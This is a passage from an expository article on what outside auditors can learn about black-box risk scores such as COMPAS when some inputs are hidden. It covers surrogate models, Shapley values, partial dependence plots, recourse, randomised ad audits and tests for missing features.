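| 20 | −1.0 | 0, 1.1, 2.2 | −1.0, 0.1, 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 30 | −1.5 | 0, 0.6, 1.2 | −1.5, −0.9, −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| 40 | −2.0 | 0, 0, 0.3 | −2.0, −2.0, −1.7 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

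A regression of score on age fits the average score at each age and gives a drop of 0.1 a year, twice the true effect. The lowest score at each age falls by 0.05 a year, which is the true effect. The correlation between age and the hidden term affects how far people's scores are above the lowest score, but not the lowest score itself.

The method fails if some age group has nobody with a hidden term of zero. Without the first 20-year-old, the lowest score at that age is 0.1, so the lowest score falls by 1.6 points between 20 and 30 instead of 0.5. The age effect would then look steeper among the young, even though it is a straight line. A single score recorded too low can also distort the estimate by moving the minimum.

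A later first arrest also lowers the COMPAS score, and the latest possible first arrest is at the person's current age. The lowest score at age 30 therefore combines the effect of being 30 with the effect of a first arrest at 30. The curve of lowest scores shows the sum of these two effects at each age, but Rudin and colleagues treat it as the age term alone.

To fit the curve, they removed fewer than ten people per score whose recorded ages looked wrong. They then used the lowest scores among people whose first arrest was at their current age and who had no known points on any subscale. There were 100 such people for the general score and 92 for the violent one. In both cases the lowest scores lay along a bent line, which they approximated with straight segments:

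| General score: ages | Change per year | Violent score: ages | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 33.3 | −0.056 | up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 33.3 to 49.8 | −0.033 | 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| over 49.8 | −0.021 | 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| | | over 47.9 | −0.026 |

A bent line contradicts the guide's formula, in which each extra year has the same effect. It also matters for ProPublica's result, because ProPublica put everyone between 25 and 45 into one age group, while on the fitted curve the general score falls by almost 0.9 points between those ages. According to the 2018 version of the article, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The regression therefore treats a typical black defendant and a typical white defendant as equally old, although the curve gives the younger one about 0.34 points more. ProPublica had the defendants' ages,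 but its broad groups left part of the age effect out of the model, and the regression can attribute that part to race.

The curve's reliability depends mainly on the zeros. Rudin and colleagues could fully check only the criminal involvement subscale, where they found people with no record at most ages. They had no data for the 22 vocational and substance-abuse items, but they argue that zeros are likely there too, because the items have only a few possible answers and the least risky answer is often a common one. But some vocational items concern jobs and wages, and few 19-year-olds may have the least risky answer to all of them. If so, part of the steep drop in the violent score before age 22 could come from the hidden items. Rudin and colleagues call the curve a conjecture and note that only the designers of COMPAS can verify it.

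### Does the score depend on race?

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from the available criminal-history items, once with race and once without. They used a linear model and three more flexible methods. The figures are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a prediction error in raw score points.

| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
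|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, another without it was almost as accurate. Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. They also reran ProPublica's regression on slightly modified data and again got a large, significant weight for race. They argue that ProPublica's model of age is probably wrong, so race could easily appear significant whether or not COMPAS uses it. They add that an accurate model that includes race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race.

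The same reasoning limits their own conclusion. An accurate model without race does not prove that COMPAS ignores race or proxies for it, and the drop in error from adding race is less negligible than it looks. Adding a yes-or-no feature to a linear regression lowers the mean squared error by the square of the feature's weight times the part of the feature's variance that the other features do not explain. That part is at most 0.25. In the linear model for the general score, the squared error fell by about 0.0125 (0.573² − 0.562²). If race is a single yes-or-no feature, its weight must be at least about 0.22 points. On the fitted curve, this equals the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33. The models with and without race can therefore predict almost equally well even if scores differ by this much between black and white defendants with the same recorded history.

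A gap of 0.22 points would not show that COMPAS uses race either, since it could come from the missing subscales or from badly measured criminal records. The models' predictions are off by about half a point with or without race, nearly as much as the curve changes between ages 20 and 30. Something outside the data accounts for much of that error. Rudin and colleagues suspected the missing subscales, and tried race as a substitute because they thought it was highly correlated with them. Race reduced the error so little that it cannot be a close substitute for whatever is missing. But the missing part could still be higher on average for black defendants, for example if it includes difficulty in finding a well-paid job.

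Neither ProPublica's regression nor the reanalysis therefore establishes whether COMPAS depends on race beyond age and criminal history. The dispute over unequal error rates is separate. The 2018 article shows that a rule using only age, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else, also wrongly flags black defendants more often, by about ten percentage points.

### The developer's reply

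Jackson and Mendoza replied for the company in a 2020 commentary on the article. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer the commentary in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

In their reply, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the article had mistaken a "clearly informal description" of the formula for a complete technical one, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the program transforms its variables. The rejoinder notes that the description is an equation, and says the correct version might use an undisclosed function of age where the guide uses age itself. According to the rejoinder, the reply suggests that the program may indeed transform age nonlinearly. That would support the claim that the effect of age is not linear, but it would not support the particular slopes.

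The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. The 2020 article says that COMPAS is based on up to 137 variables. The company, equivant, had already objected to this number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study. It said that most of the 137 items are needs factors, which identify what help a defendant requires and do not enter the risk score. Jackson and Mendoza described the model as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. The count also depends on what is considered an input, since the guide's formula for that score has five terms, three of which summarise the 26 items. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a jail in New Mexico, still says that the program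 combines information from 137 questions to produce risk classifications.

The hidden-feature problem remains even though COMPAS uses 26 items and two ages, not the 137 inputs an outsider might have assumed. The outsider lacks 22 of the items for the general score and 15 for the violent one.

Jackson and Mendoza raised a more damaging point about the test of the age curve. Rudin and colleagues had argued that the curve captured the whole effect of age, because models of the remainder were about equally accurate with and without age as a feature (0.507 and 0.513 for boosted trees on the general score). Jackson and Mendoza objected that both versions included age at first arrest, which correlates with age and can serve as a proxy for it. Similar errors would therefore reveal little about whether any age effect remained. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for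 an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one. That is relevant, but the comparison still needed a version that used neither age nor age at first arrest.

Jackson and Mendoza also corrected the article's measure of criminal history, saying that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. Rudin and colleagues had been surprised to find that both scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. When they plotted the general score's remainder against prior charges, they could find no smooth lower edge like the one for age. A somewhat clearer edge appeared when they redid the plot with arrests, and they now think that cleaner records might reveal the dependence. Part of the apparent weakness may therefore have come from using charges instead of arrests. The method is also less likely to work for criminal history than for age, because it needs someone at every length of criminal record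 who has zeros for work, schooling and drugs.

Rudin and colleagues also assumed that hidden terms can only raise a score, so they argued that missing information could explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low. They found people with serious records and very low scores for violent recidivism, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who received a 1, and suspected errors in the program's input data. But this inference holds only if criminal history raises the score substantially, and their own reconstruction had found a weak effect. An outsider cannot tell whether the scores contained errors or the reconstruction had missed how the program uses criminal records.

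Jackson and Mendoza also noted that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. The rejoinder responds that defendants do not have this access, and uses the dispute to argue for published formulas. Someone with an agency's access could have settled most of these questions by looking at how COMPAS computes its scores.

### A range of surrogates instead of one

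ProPublica disagreed with Rudin and colleagues partly because race had different weights in surrogate models with similar accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed model class reliance, which gives the range of a feature's importance across all the surrogates that fit well.

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The class might be all linear models, and the tolerance might be an error at most 10% above the best. A model's reliance on a feature is its error after the feature's values are shuffled among the cases, divided by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 1.5 means shuffling raises the error by half.

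Suppose the score is the number of prior arrests plus a hidden part unrelated to anything the explainer sees, each with a variance of 1. The explainer sees arrests and charges, whose correlation is 0.8. A surrogate that uses only arrests has a mean squared error of 1, and its ratio for charges is 1. A surrogate that gives arrests and charges a weight of 0.5 each has an error of 1.1, still within the tolerance. Shuffling charges raises that error to 1.5, so the ratio is 1.36, the highest for any linear surrogate within the tolerance. An explainer who reports only one of these surrogates would say either that charges do not matter or that they matter as much as arrests.

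According to Rudin and colleagues' summary, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took all the models that approximate the COMPAS score with low error and found the ones that depend most and least on race. In the error table above, the boosted trees without race have a squared error about 6% higher than those with race, so with a tolerance of 10%, the low end of this range would be a model that does not use race at all. Models that fit about equally well can support either ProPublica's claim or the opposite claim, and reporting the range prevents either side from presenting its own model as the only reading of the data.

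However, every surrogate in the range uses only the seen features, so the vocational subscale has no range. The ranges for the seen features can also be wrong. In the third row of the previous section's first table, the classifier outputs 2z and ignores x, which has a correlation of 0.6 with z. The best surrogate on x alone has a squared error of 2.56, and the linear surrogates within 10% of that error have ratios for x between 1.59 and 2.45. A surrogate that gave x no weight would have an error of 4, which is too high to qualify. Every surrogate that fits well therefore relies on x, and an explainer would wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that the classifier does too.

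## Does being able to query the classifier solve the problem?

Outsiders could not submit invented defendants to COMPAS, but they can enter invented applicants in a lender's online form. What an explainer learns from doing so depends on what happens to the unknown features z when she changes the known features x.

Suppose the score is f = −x + 2z, where x is the average rent around the applicant's address and z is the rating from the bought record, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The explainer submits two forms that differ by one standard deviation in average rent.

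| Type of query | What happens to z | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully controlled: she sets both inputs | Stays where she puts it | −1 |
| Fixed: the lender looks up the record by name | Stays at this applicant's value | −1 |
| Recomputed: the lender looks up the record by address | Rises by 0.6 | −1 + 2 × 0.6 = +0.2 |

With full control she can also raise z alone, see the score rise by 2, and recover the whole formula. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's effect by an ideal experiment of this kind, which changes one input while holding every other input at a chosen value. The paper estimates the effect from recorded data, assuming that the data include every common cause. If the data omit one, the estimate can be badly wrong. For classifier A above, which outputs z and ignores x, the paper's formula subtracts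 the share of positive outputs at x = 0 from the share at x = 1 and gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the experiment would give 0.

### Fixed and recomputed inputs

Querying the classifier with z held fixed can settle questions that no amount of audit data can. If the explainer submits two queries for the same person and changes only x, the output changes if the classifier copies x and stays the same if it copies z. The same two queries distinguish a classifier that outputs z from one that outputs x XOR z, which an experiment that compares only group averages could not do.

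However, the answer holds only for that person's z. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, describe a lender that approves anyone with a credit score over 700 and more than $3,000 in the bank. They look for but-for causes, the smallest sets of features that one could change to reverse the decision. For an applicant with a credit score of 750 and a balance of $2,500, the balance is the only but-for cause. An explainer who cannot see or change the credit score would still find this cause by raising the balance. For another applicant with the same balance but a credit score of 650, raising the balance changes nothing, so she would wrongly conclude that the balance does not matter, when this applicant needs to raise both.

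The explainer also can't learn the weight of z from a fixed query. The lender could multiply the rating by 2 or by 20, and the difference between her two scores would still be −1. Suppose she runs SHAP on such queries for an applicant with x = 1 and z = 1, whose score is 1. SHAP starts from 2, the average score over other values of x, and gives x a value of −1. The value for x is correct, but the explanation presents the starting value of 2 as a baseline, even though it comes entirely from the applicant's record.

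When the lender recomputes z, the change of +0.2 is the right answer only for someone who plans to move. The explainer cannot split this change into its parts, because a lender that ignored the record and gave rent a weight of 0.2 would respond the same way.

Zhao (2024) gives an extreme version in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*. Two statistically independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a program outputs X₂. If X₂ comes from its own coin toss, changing X₁ has no effect on the output. If X₂ is instead the product of X₁ and a separate coin toss, changing X₁ always reverses the output. The two arrangements use the same program and produce identical data, and differ only in whether changing X₁ changes X₂.

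### The dispute over Shapley values

When features are correlated, the interventional Shapley value can differ from the conditional one (called "observational" above). Query access matters because computing the interventional value requires the classifier's outputs for combinations of feature values that nobody recorded.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so they approximated them with averages that ignore the correlation between features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was conceptually right and the definition wrong, and that researchers working on better estimates of the conditional average were making SHAP worse. They objected that the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the function ignores, as it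 did to body mass index in the earlier example.

Their argument depends on distinguishing a person's true features from the values that go into the program. The program's output depends only on those values, so we can change one input and leave the others at their usual distribution without knowing whether or how income affects debt in the real world.

Querying the classifier is less helpful when the system looks up some features out of the explainer's sight. When she types a new address into the lender's form, the system fetches a new record before the program runs, so two inputs change together. The argument of Janzing and colleagues is about intervening on the program's inputs, but she is intervening on the form.

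Chen and colleagues replied that the choice depends on whether one wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They also reduced the conflict in their gene data by training a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. With that model, the interventional ranking found more of the genes that mattered. Fitting it took seconds, while the main step in computing the conditional version took six hours. However, this option requires retraining the model, which an outsider studying a lender cannot do.

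The main objection to the interventional version is that it combines values that never occur together, such as an age of 20 and thirty years in the same job. The classifier's answers to such cases may be arbitrary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can make attributions misleading when features are highly correlated. It also reports a study in which analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that samples every absent feature independently, although this variant produces even more unrealistic cases.

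*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious issues with both versions. The conditional version requires a further model of how the features relate to each other, and the interventional version tests the classifier on inputs unlike those it learned from. The paper also describes a disagreement over "indirect influence", which is credit given to a feature that the classifier ignores but that carries information about one it uses. Some researchers want an audit to report this. Someone checking whether a lender's scores carry information about race might agree, but an applicant asking what to change would not.

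Two later proposals use causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures a feature's total effect on the prediction and splits it into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features. For the lender that looks up records by address, with x = 1 and z = 1, rent contributes 0.2 if it comes first, because the record changes with it, and −1 if the record is already fixed. Rent's value is the average, −0.4, which consists of a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +0.6 through the record. *cc-Shapley* (2026) deals with real outcomes instead of a classifier's outputs. Conditioning on one feature can create a correlation between another feature and the outcome, so the method sets the other features by intervention. Both proposals require knowledge of which features influence which, and an explainer who does not know that a record exists cannot supply it.

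According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), widely used software such as TreeSHAP offers more than one version, and recent releases use the interventional one by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper state which version it uses.

### When a partial dependence plot describes a cause

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one varies a feature. To draw the point for a rent of 1, one sets everybody's rent to 1, keeps their other features as they are, runs the model on each person and averages the results:

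PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ)

Here g is the model and cᵢ is the set of person i's other features. Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate from recorded data what would happen if someone set x. The plot therefore shows the causal effect of x on the real outcome if the model predicts well, none of the other features is an effect of x, and together those features block every "back-door path", roughly every route by which a common cause links x to the outcome.

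A hidden common cause violates the blocking condition. Zhao and Hastie, for example, trained three models to predict house prices using data on 506 areas of Boston. In their plots, prices appeared to change little with air pollution until it reached a certain level, above which they fell. To read this as a causal effect, they had to assume that pollution does not influence any of the other recorded features and that those features block every back-door path. They leave open whether the fall is a real effect or comes from remaining confounding. If factory noise accompanied the worst pollution and nobody had recorded it, the plot could show the same fall even if buyers did not care about the air.

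Zhao points out that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically for the output of the program itself. When someone sets x, the output is f(x, z) by construction, so no outside variable can interfere. An explainer can use this without seeing z, provided that the lender keeps each person's record fixed. Suppose three volunteers have hidden ratings of −1, 0 and 1, and each submits one form with x = 0 and one with x = 1. Their scores are −2, 0 and 2 when x = 0, and −3, −1 and 1 when x = 1. The average falls from 0 to −1, so the explainer finds the correct effect of x, a decrease of 1, without seeing the ratings.

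The guarantee covers the lender's program but not a mimic trained on rent alone. The explainer controls every input of the mimic, but she introduced the confounding when she trained it.

If a seen feature influences other inputs, the plot shows only its direct effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) prove this in *Causal Dependence Plots* and propose a companion plot in which the other inputs respond to the change. In their example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Apart from random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If P rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays the same, the salary falls by 0.75. But the same rise in P raises funding by 1.75, so the salary rises by 1 overall.

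These two answers correspond to the fixed and recomputed queries. Drawing the companion plot requires a causal model of the inputs, which Loftus and colleagues say can come from expert knowledge or from data. Their example also shows that using a classifier to learn about the world can mislead. A random forest trained on the simulated data showed a rising direct dependence on parental income, although the true direct effect falls.

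### Advice that fails when a hidden input moves

An applicant may act on a counterfactual explanation. In the lender's case, fixed queries suggest that an applicant would gain one point by moving to an area where rents are one standard deviation lower. If the lender then looks up her record by her new address, the rating falls by 0.6, and she loses 0.2 points overall by following an explanation that was correct about the formula.

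Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the same problem for features that everyone can see. Advice to raise one's income assumes that everything else stays the same, but people raise their incomes by changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working more hours. If the lender also counts time in the current job, each of these actions can change both that and income.

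Suppose the lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years has 46 points, so the advice from a counterfactual explanation is to earn $4,000 more.

| Action | Income | Years in job | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
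| None | $40,000 | 3 | 46 | Refused |
| Takes a new job that pays $5,000 more | $45,000 | 0 | 45 | Refused |
| Waits a year for a $2,000 raise | $42,000 | 4 | 50 | Approved |

An applicant who does half of what the advice asks gets the loan, but one who does more than it asks ends up with a lower score than before. An explainer who could see both features could warn her. If the lender took the years from an employer's database and the explainer knew only about income, the advice would still pass every test she could run, because changing the income on the form would not change the years in the database.

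Research on algorithmic recourse looks for actions that will reverse a decision. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show that no one can guarantee recourse without the true equations by which features affect each other, so they look for actions that succeed with high probability. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) draws on methods that estimate hidden confounders from patterns in the recorded data. These methods work only if the patterns reveal the confounders reasonably well.

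von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, allow hidden confounding and calculate a range for the result. They assume that every feature has a limited number of values and that one knows which features influence which. They then consider every way in which one feature could respond to another, and find the lowest and highest expected scores that fit the data.

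An invented example shows how much harm hidden confounding does. A classifier gives people with low incomes a score of 0.3 and people with high incomes 0.8, and approves scores above 0.5. 50% of people without a professional certificate have high incomes, compared with 90% of people with one. An applicant with a low income and no certificate asks whether getting a certificate would help.

If nothing hidden affects both certificates and incomes, the certificate must raise the incomes of at least 40% of people, the difference between 90% and 50%. These people are all among the 50% who would have low incomes without it, so at least 80% of people in her position would benefit. Her expected score with the certificate is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. If something hidden, such as family wealth, may affect both, people with certificates could differ from her in any way. Her expected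 score could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so nobody can promise her approval.

von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending the cheapest action whose lowest expected score is above 0.5. Even this is a guarantee only on average. Knowing that hidden causes link only some of the features can narrow the range, though the calculation becomes harder. In their method, the hidden variables influence the applicant's features, but the classifier's own inputs are all visible. If the lender also used a bought record, the scores of 0.3 and 0.8 would themselves vary from person to person, and the calculation would need a range for the record as well.

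### Randomised audits

An advertising system has too many unknown inputs for anyone to hold them fixed. The ads on a page can depend on the time of day and on what rival advertisers are bidding, so two visits may show different ads even if the visitor has changed nothing. An auditor can instead assign x at random to many accounts. The hidden inputs still vary, but on average they do not differ between accounts given different values of x.

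Datta, Tschantz and Datta built a tool for this purpose called AdFisher, described in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). It starts many fresh browsers, randomly divides them into two groups, gives each group a different setting or browsing history, and collects the ads that Google shows them on the same news site. The auditors then train a classifier on some of the browsers to predict a browser's group from its ads, and test it on the rest.

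The test calculates how often randomly reshuffling the group labels would produce a difference as large as the real one. If an auditor sets five of ten browsers to "female" at random, and an ad appears on exactly the other five, the chance of that split is 1 in 252 if the setting has no effect. The auditor can work this out without knowing how the advertising system works or what other inputs it has.

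In one experiment, researchers set 500 browsers to "male" and 500 to "female" on Google's ad settings page and had all of them visit websites about jobs. A coaching service was promoting jobs paying over $200,000, and Google then showed the service's ads to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. The researchers had assigned the setting at random, so the difference must have come from the setting or from chance. They could not determine why the setting would have this effect. Google's system, the advertiser's choices and competition from other advertisers could each have produced it.

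Sunlight, a system that Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues presented in 2015, tests many inputs at once, such as emails on different subjects. Each test account receives a random selection of these inputs. For every ad, the system uses some of the accounts to find a small set of inputs that predicts which accounts see it, then checks the prediction on the remaining accounts. It also corrects for the number of ads tested. Without this correction, about 50 of 1,000 untargeted ads would appear targeted by chance at a 5% threshold. In Gmail, the researchers found ads associated with emails on sensitive subjects such as health. This seemed to contradict Google's statements about its advertising.

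Both audits estimate the recomputed effect. Changing the gender setting may lead the system to infer interests or offer the browser to different advertisers, and the difference in ads includes all these effects. This is the right quantity for deciding whether women and men are treated differently. The audits also report averages, so they can miss an input whose effects on different accounts cancel out, as in the XOR example. Testing both settings repeatedly on the same account could reveal the input's effect, but only if the ads varied little from one visit to the next.

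### When another organisation holds the columns

Sometimes the explainer knows that hidden features exist and who holds them. In vertical federated learning, several organisations train one model using different features of the same people. A bank might hold incomes and debts while a shop holds purchases, and neither shows its data to the other. To score a customer, each organisation computes its part, and the system combines the results.

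*Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (Wang, 2019) proposes giving the organisation that asks for an explanation, such as a bank, a separate Shapley value for each of its own features and one combined value for all the features held by the other organisation. The method treats these as a single feature that is either present or absent. To make it absent, the other organisation replaces the customer's real values with reference values, and the bank sees only the resulting score.

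From the combined value, the bank can see how far its own features account for a score, which is unclear from an ordinary fixed query. But the combined value can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose the score is x + 2z₁ − 2z₂, every feature equals 1 for this customer, and the reference values are all 0. The bank's feature gets 1 and the shop's block gets 0, although each of the shop's two features moves the score by twice as much as the bank's.

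Grouping can even change the Shapley value of a feature that the bank sees. If the score is the product x·z₁·z₂, with the same values, it is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 when the three are separate. When the shop's two features form a block, x and the block each get 1/2. This cannot happen when the score is a simple sum, but a bank that doesn't know the shop's part of the model cannot tell which case it is in.

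The method also depends on the other organisation's cooperation, and the bank must trust it to switch its columns on and off as requested. An outsider with fixed queries could do a similar calculation with volunteers' help. For f = −x + 2z, she would submit many values of x in one applicant's name and compare the average score with the population's average. If the applicant has z = 1, his average is 2 and the population's is 0, so the features she cannot see together add 2 points to his score. She would still not know whether those points came from one record or twenty, or what the applicant could do about them.

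## How can an explainer tell that information is missing?

A bank that shares a model with a shop knows that it cannot see some of the inputs. An outsider with audit data usually doesn't know whether any are missing. If her surrogate reproduces the scores poorly, a feature may be missing, or the surrogate may be too simple for the classifier. If it reproduces them well, it may still be relying on a proxy for a missing feature. She needs further evidence to distinguish these cases, such as what people did after the classifier scored them.

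### Two models that go wrong on the same people

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test for audit data that include real outcomes, such as whether each defendant reoffended. The auditor trains a mimic to predict the classifier's score from the seen features, then trains a second model on the same people and features to predict the real outcome. She measures each model's error for every person and checks whether the two errors tend to be large for the same people.

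If the score depends on a hidden feature that also helps to predict the outcome, neither the mimic nor the outcome model has that feature, so both should do worst on the people for whom it matters most. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with identical records, 200 have a drug problem that the data do not show. The classifier gives those 200 a score of 9 and everyone else a score of 4. Neither model can tell the two groups apart, so for every defendant the mimic predicts the average score, 5, and the outcome model predicts the average rate of reoffending, 40%.

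| | No drug problem (800 people) | Drug problem (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 9 |
| Mimic's error | 1 | 4 |
| Share who reoffend | 30% | 80% |
| Outcome model's average error | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The outcome model is off by 0.6 for each person who reoffends and by 0.4 for each person who doesn't. Its error is therefore larger on average among people with a drug problem. The mimic's error is also larger in this group, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.41.

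Tan and colleagues also compare what the two models learned. Both are sums of curves, including curves for pairs of features if needed, so an auditor can subtract one model's curves from the other's. For COMPAS, the curves for prior offences were nearly the same, but the mimic assigned more risk to black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. A missing feature could produce such a gap, but so could a formula that is simpler than reality or a shortage of data. A shortage of data may explain why the curves also differed for defendants over 70, who made up only 0.5% of the sample. Comparing the curves cannot show which explanation is right. The test of correlated errors is meant to check for a missing feature.

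### Results for four risk scores

Tan and colleagues first checked their mimic on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula that estimates from New York police records whether a person stopped in the street has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Given 40 features of 126,457 stops, the mimic recovered these three weights and gave every other feature a weight of 0.

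The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The public dataset has 16 features, and the police say the score uses 8 of them. A mimic trained on all 16 gave importance to those 8 and none to the rest. The unused features, which include race and sex, did help to predict real shootings, so their lack of importance in the mimic was not simply because they were uninformative.

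These checks support the mimic when the data contain every input, but they do not validate the test for missing features. One could validate that test directly by withholding one of the eight inputs from the Chicago data and checking whether the errors became correlated, but Tan and colleagues report no such trial.

They then ran the test on these two scores, as well as on COMPAS and the risk ratings of Lending Club, an online lender. The table gives a 95% interval for the correlation and the lowest typical error (root mean square error) of any mimic they tried.

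| Score | Scale | Correlation of errors | Lowest mimic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 to 10 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Lending Club | 2 to 36 | between 0.00 and 0.03 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0 to 500 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 14.0 |
| New York weapon formula | 0 to 5 | between 0.00 and 0.03 | 0.00 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear correlation. The result for the weapon formula is weak evidence, because the mimic reproduced that score exactly and so had no errors to correlate.

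The size of the mimic's error also suggests that the mimic lacks features COMPAS uses. A linear model had an error of 2.11, a sum of curves 2.01, and a random forest, which can represent far more complicated rules, 2.02. If COMPAS scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 2.87, so an error of 2 would leave almost half of the variation unexplained. Adding training data barely helped either. Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people who had scores but no outcomes, which reduced the mimic's error from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. They conclude that missing features are a more pressing problem for COMPAS than a lack of cases.

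That conclusion is almost certainly right, since ProPublica's data lack the COMPAS items on work, schooling and drugs. The test therefore detected a real gap, but this is a single case, and a correlation of 0.10 does not show which features are missing or how much their absence distorts the mimic's curves.

### When the test misses a feature or raises a false alarm

The test can only find hidden features that predict the outcome. If 40% of both groups in the invented example reoffend, the outcome model's average error is 0.48 in each group and the correlation is zero, although the mimic is still off by 4 points for every fifth person. Tan and colleagues state this limit, which is serious for an auditor looking for discrimination. If a lender deducted points for foreign-sounding surnames, and people with such names repaid as reliably as others, the test would not detect this hidden input,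 despite its large effect on scores.

A hidden feature is also hard to detect when it is strongly correlated with a seen one. At a correlation of 0.95, the seen feature accounts for 90% of the hidden feature's variation, so only the remaining 10% can show up in the errors.

Using only the size of the errors, and not their direction, can also hide missing information. If half of the invented defendants had a drug problem instead of a fifth, the mimic would predict 6.5 for everybody and be off by 2.5 every time, and an error that never varies in size cannot correlate with anything. If reoffending were more common, the correlation could be negative. Suppose a fifth of defendants have a drug problem, and the reoffending rate is 90% for them and 60% for the others. The outcome model would predict 66% for everybody, and its average error would be 0.37 for people with a drug problem and 0.47 for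 people without one. Keeping the signs of the errors solves both problems in these examples, because both models predict too little for people with a drug problem and too much for the others.

False alarms occur when the mimic and the outcome model both fit badly in the same region for a reason other than missing information. Suppose the data contain everything that predicts reoffending, and half of the defendants have a 10% risk while the other half have a 50% risk. Even a perfect outcome model has an average error of 0.18 in the low-risk half and 0.50 in the other half, because the outcomes are partly random. If the mimic's curves happen to be off by 0.5 points in the low-risk half and by 2 points in the other, the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.69. An auditor could make false alarms less likely by comparing errors only among people with similar predicted risks.

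A model that is too simple can have the same effect. When Tan and colleagues predicted reoffending, they found strong interactions between being very young and other features, such as sex and the seriousness of the charge. Two models without interactions could both misjudge the same young defendants. For COMPAS, allowing pairs of features to interact lowered the mimic's error only from 2.01 to 2.00, so overly simple curves probably don't explain the test's positive result. Poor records are harder to rule out. If the data give the wrong number of prior offences for some people, both models will make errors on those people, and the test cannot distinguish a missing feature from a badly recorded one.

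### Identical cases with different scores

A simpler check, which needs no outcomes or models, is to look for two people who match on every feature the explainer has but have different scores. Most scoring programs return the same score for the same inputs. With such a program, different scores mean that it received different inputs for the two people or that someone made an error.

This check also measures how much is missing. Suppose four defendants have identical recorded features and scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Any surrogate that uses only those features must give all four the same prediction. The best prediction is the average, 5, which leaves a root mean squared error of about 2.2. With many matching pairs, the explainer can square the difference between the two scores in each pair, average the squares and halve the result. This estimates the lowest mean squared error that any surrogate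 using those features could achieve for people like those in the pairs. Tan and colleagues inferred from the failure of several kinds of surrogate that none could imitate COMPAS well. A calculation from matching pairs would cover every possible kind, including those they did not try.

Comparing cases with identical recorded features can also reveal hidden inputs that are unrelated to the outcome being predicted. If a lender deducts points for certain surnames and surname is not a recorded feature, two applicants with identical forms but different surnames would expose the deduction when their scores differed. An outsider who can query the lender doesn't have to wait for such a pair to appear in the data, because two volunteers can submit the same form under their own names.

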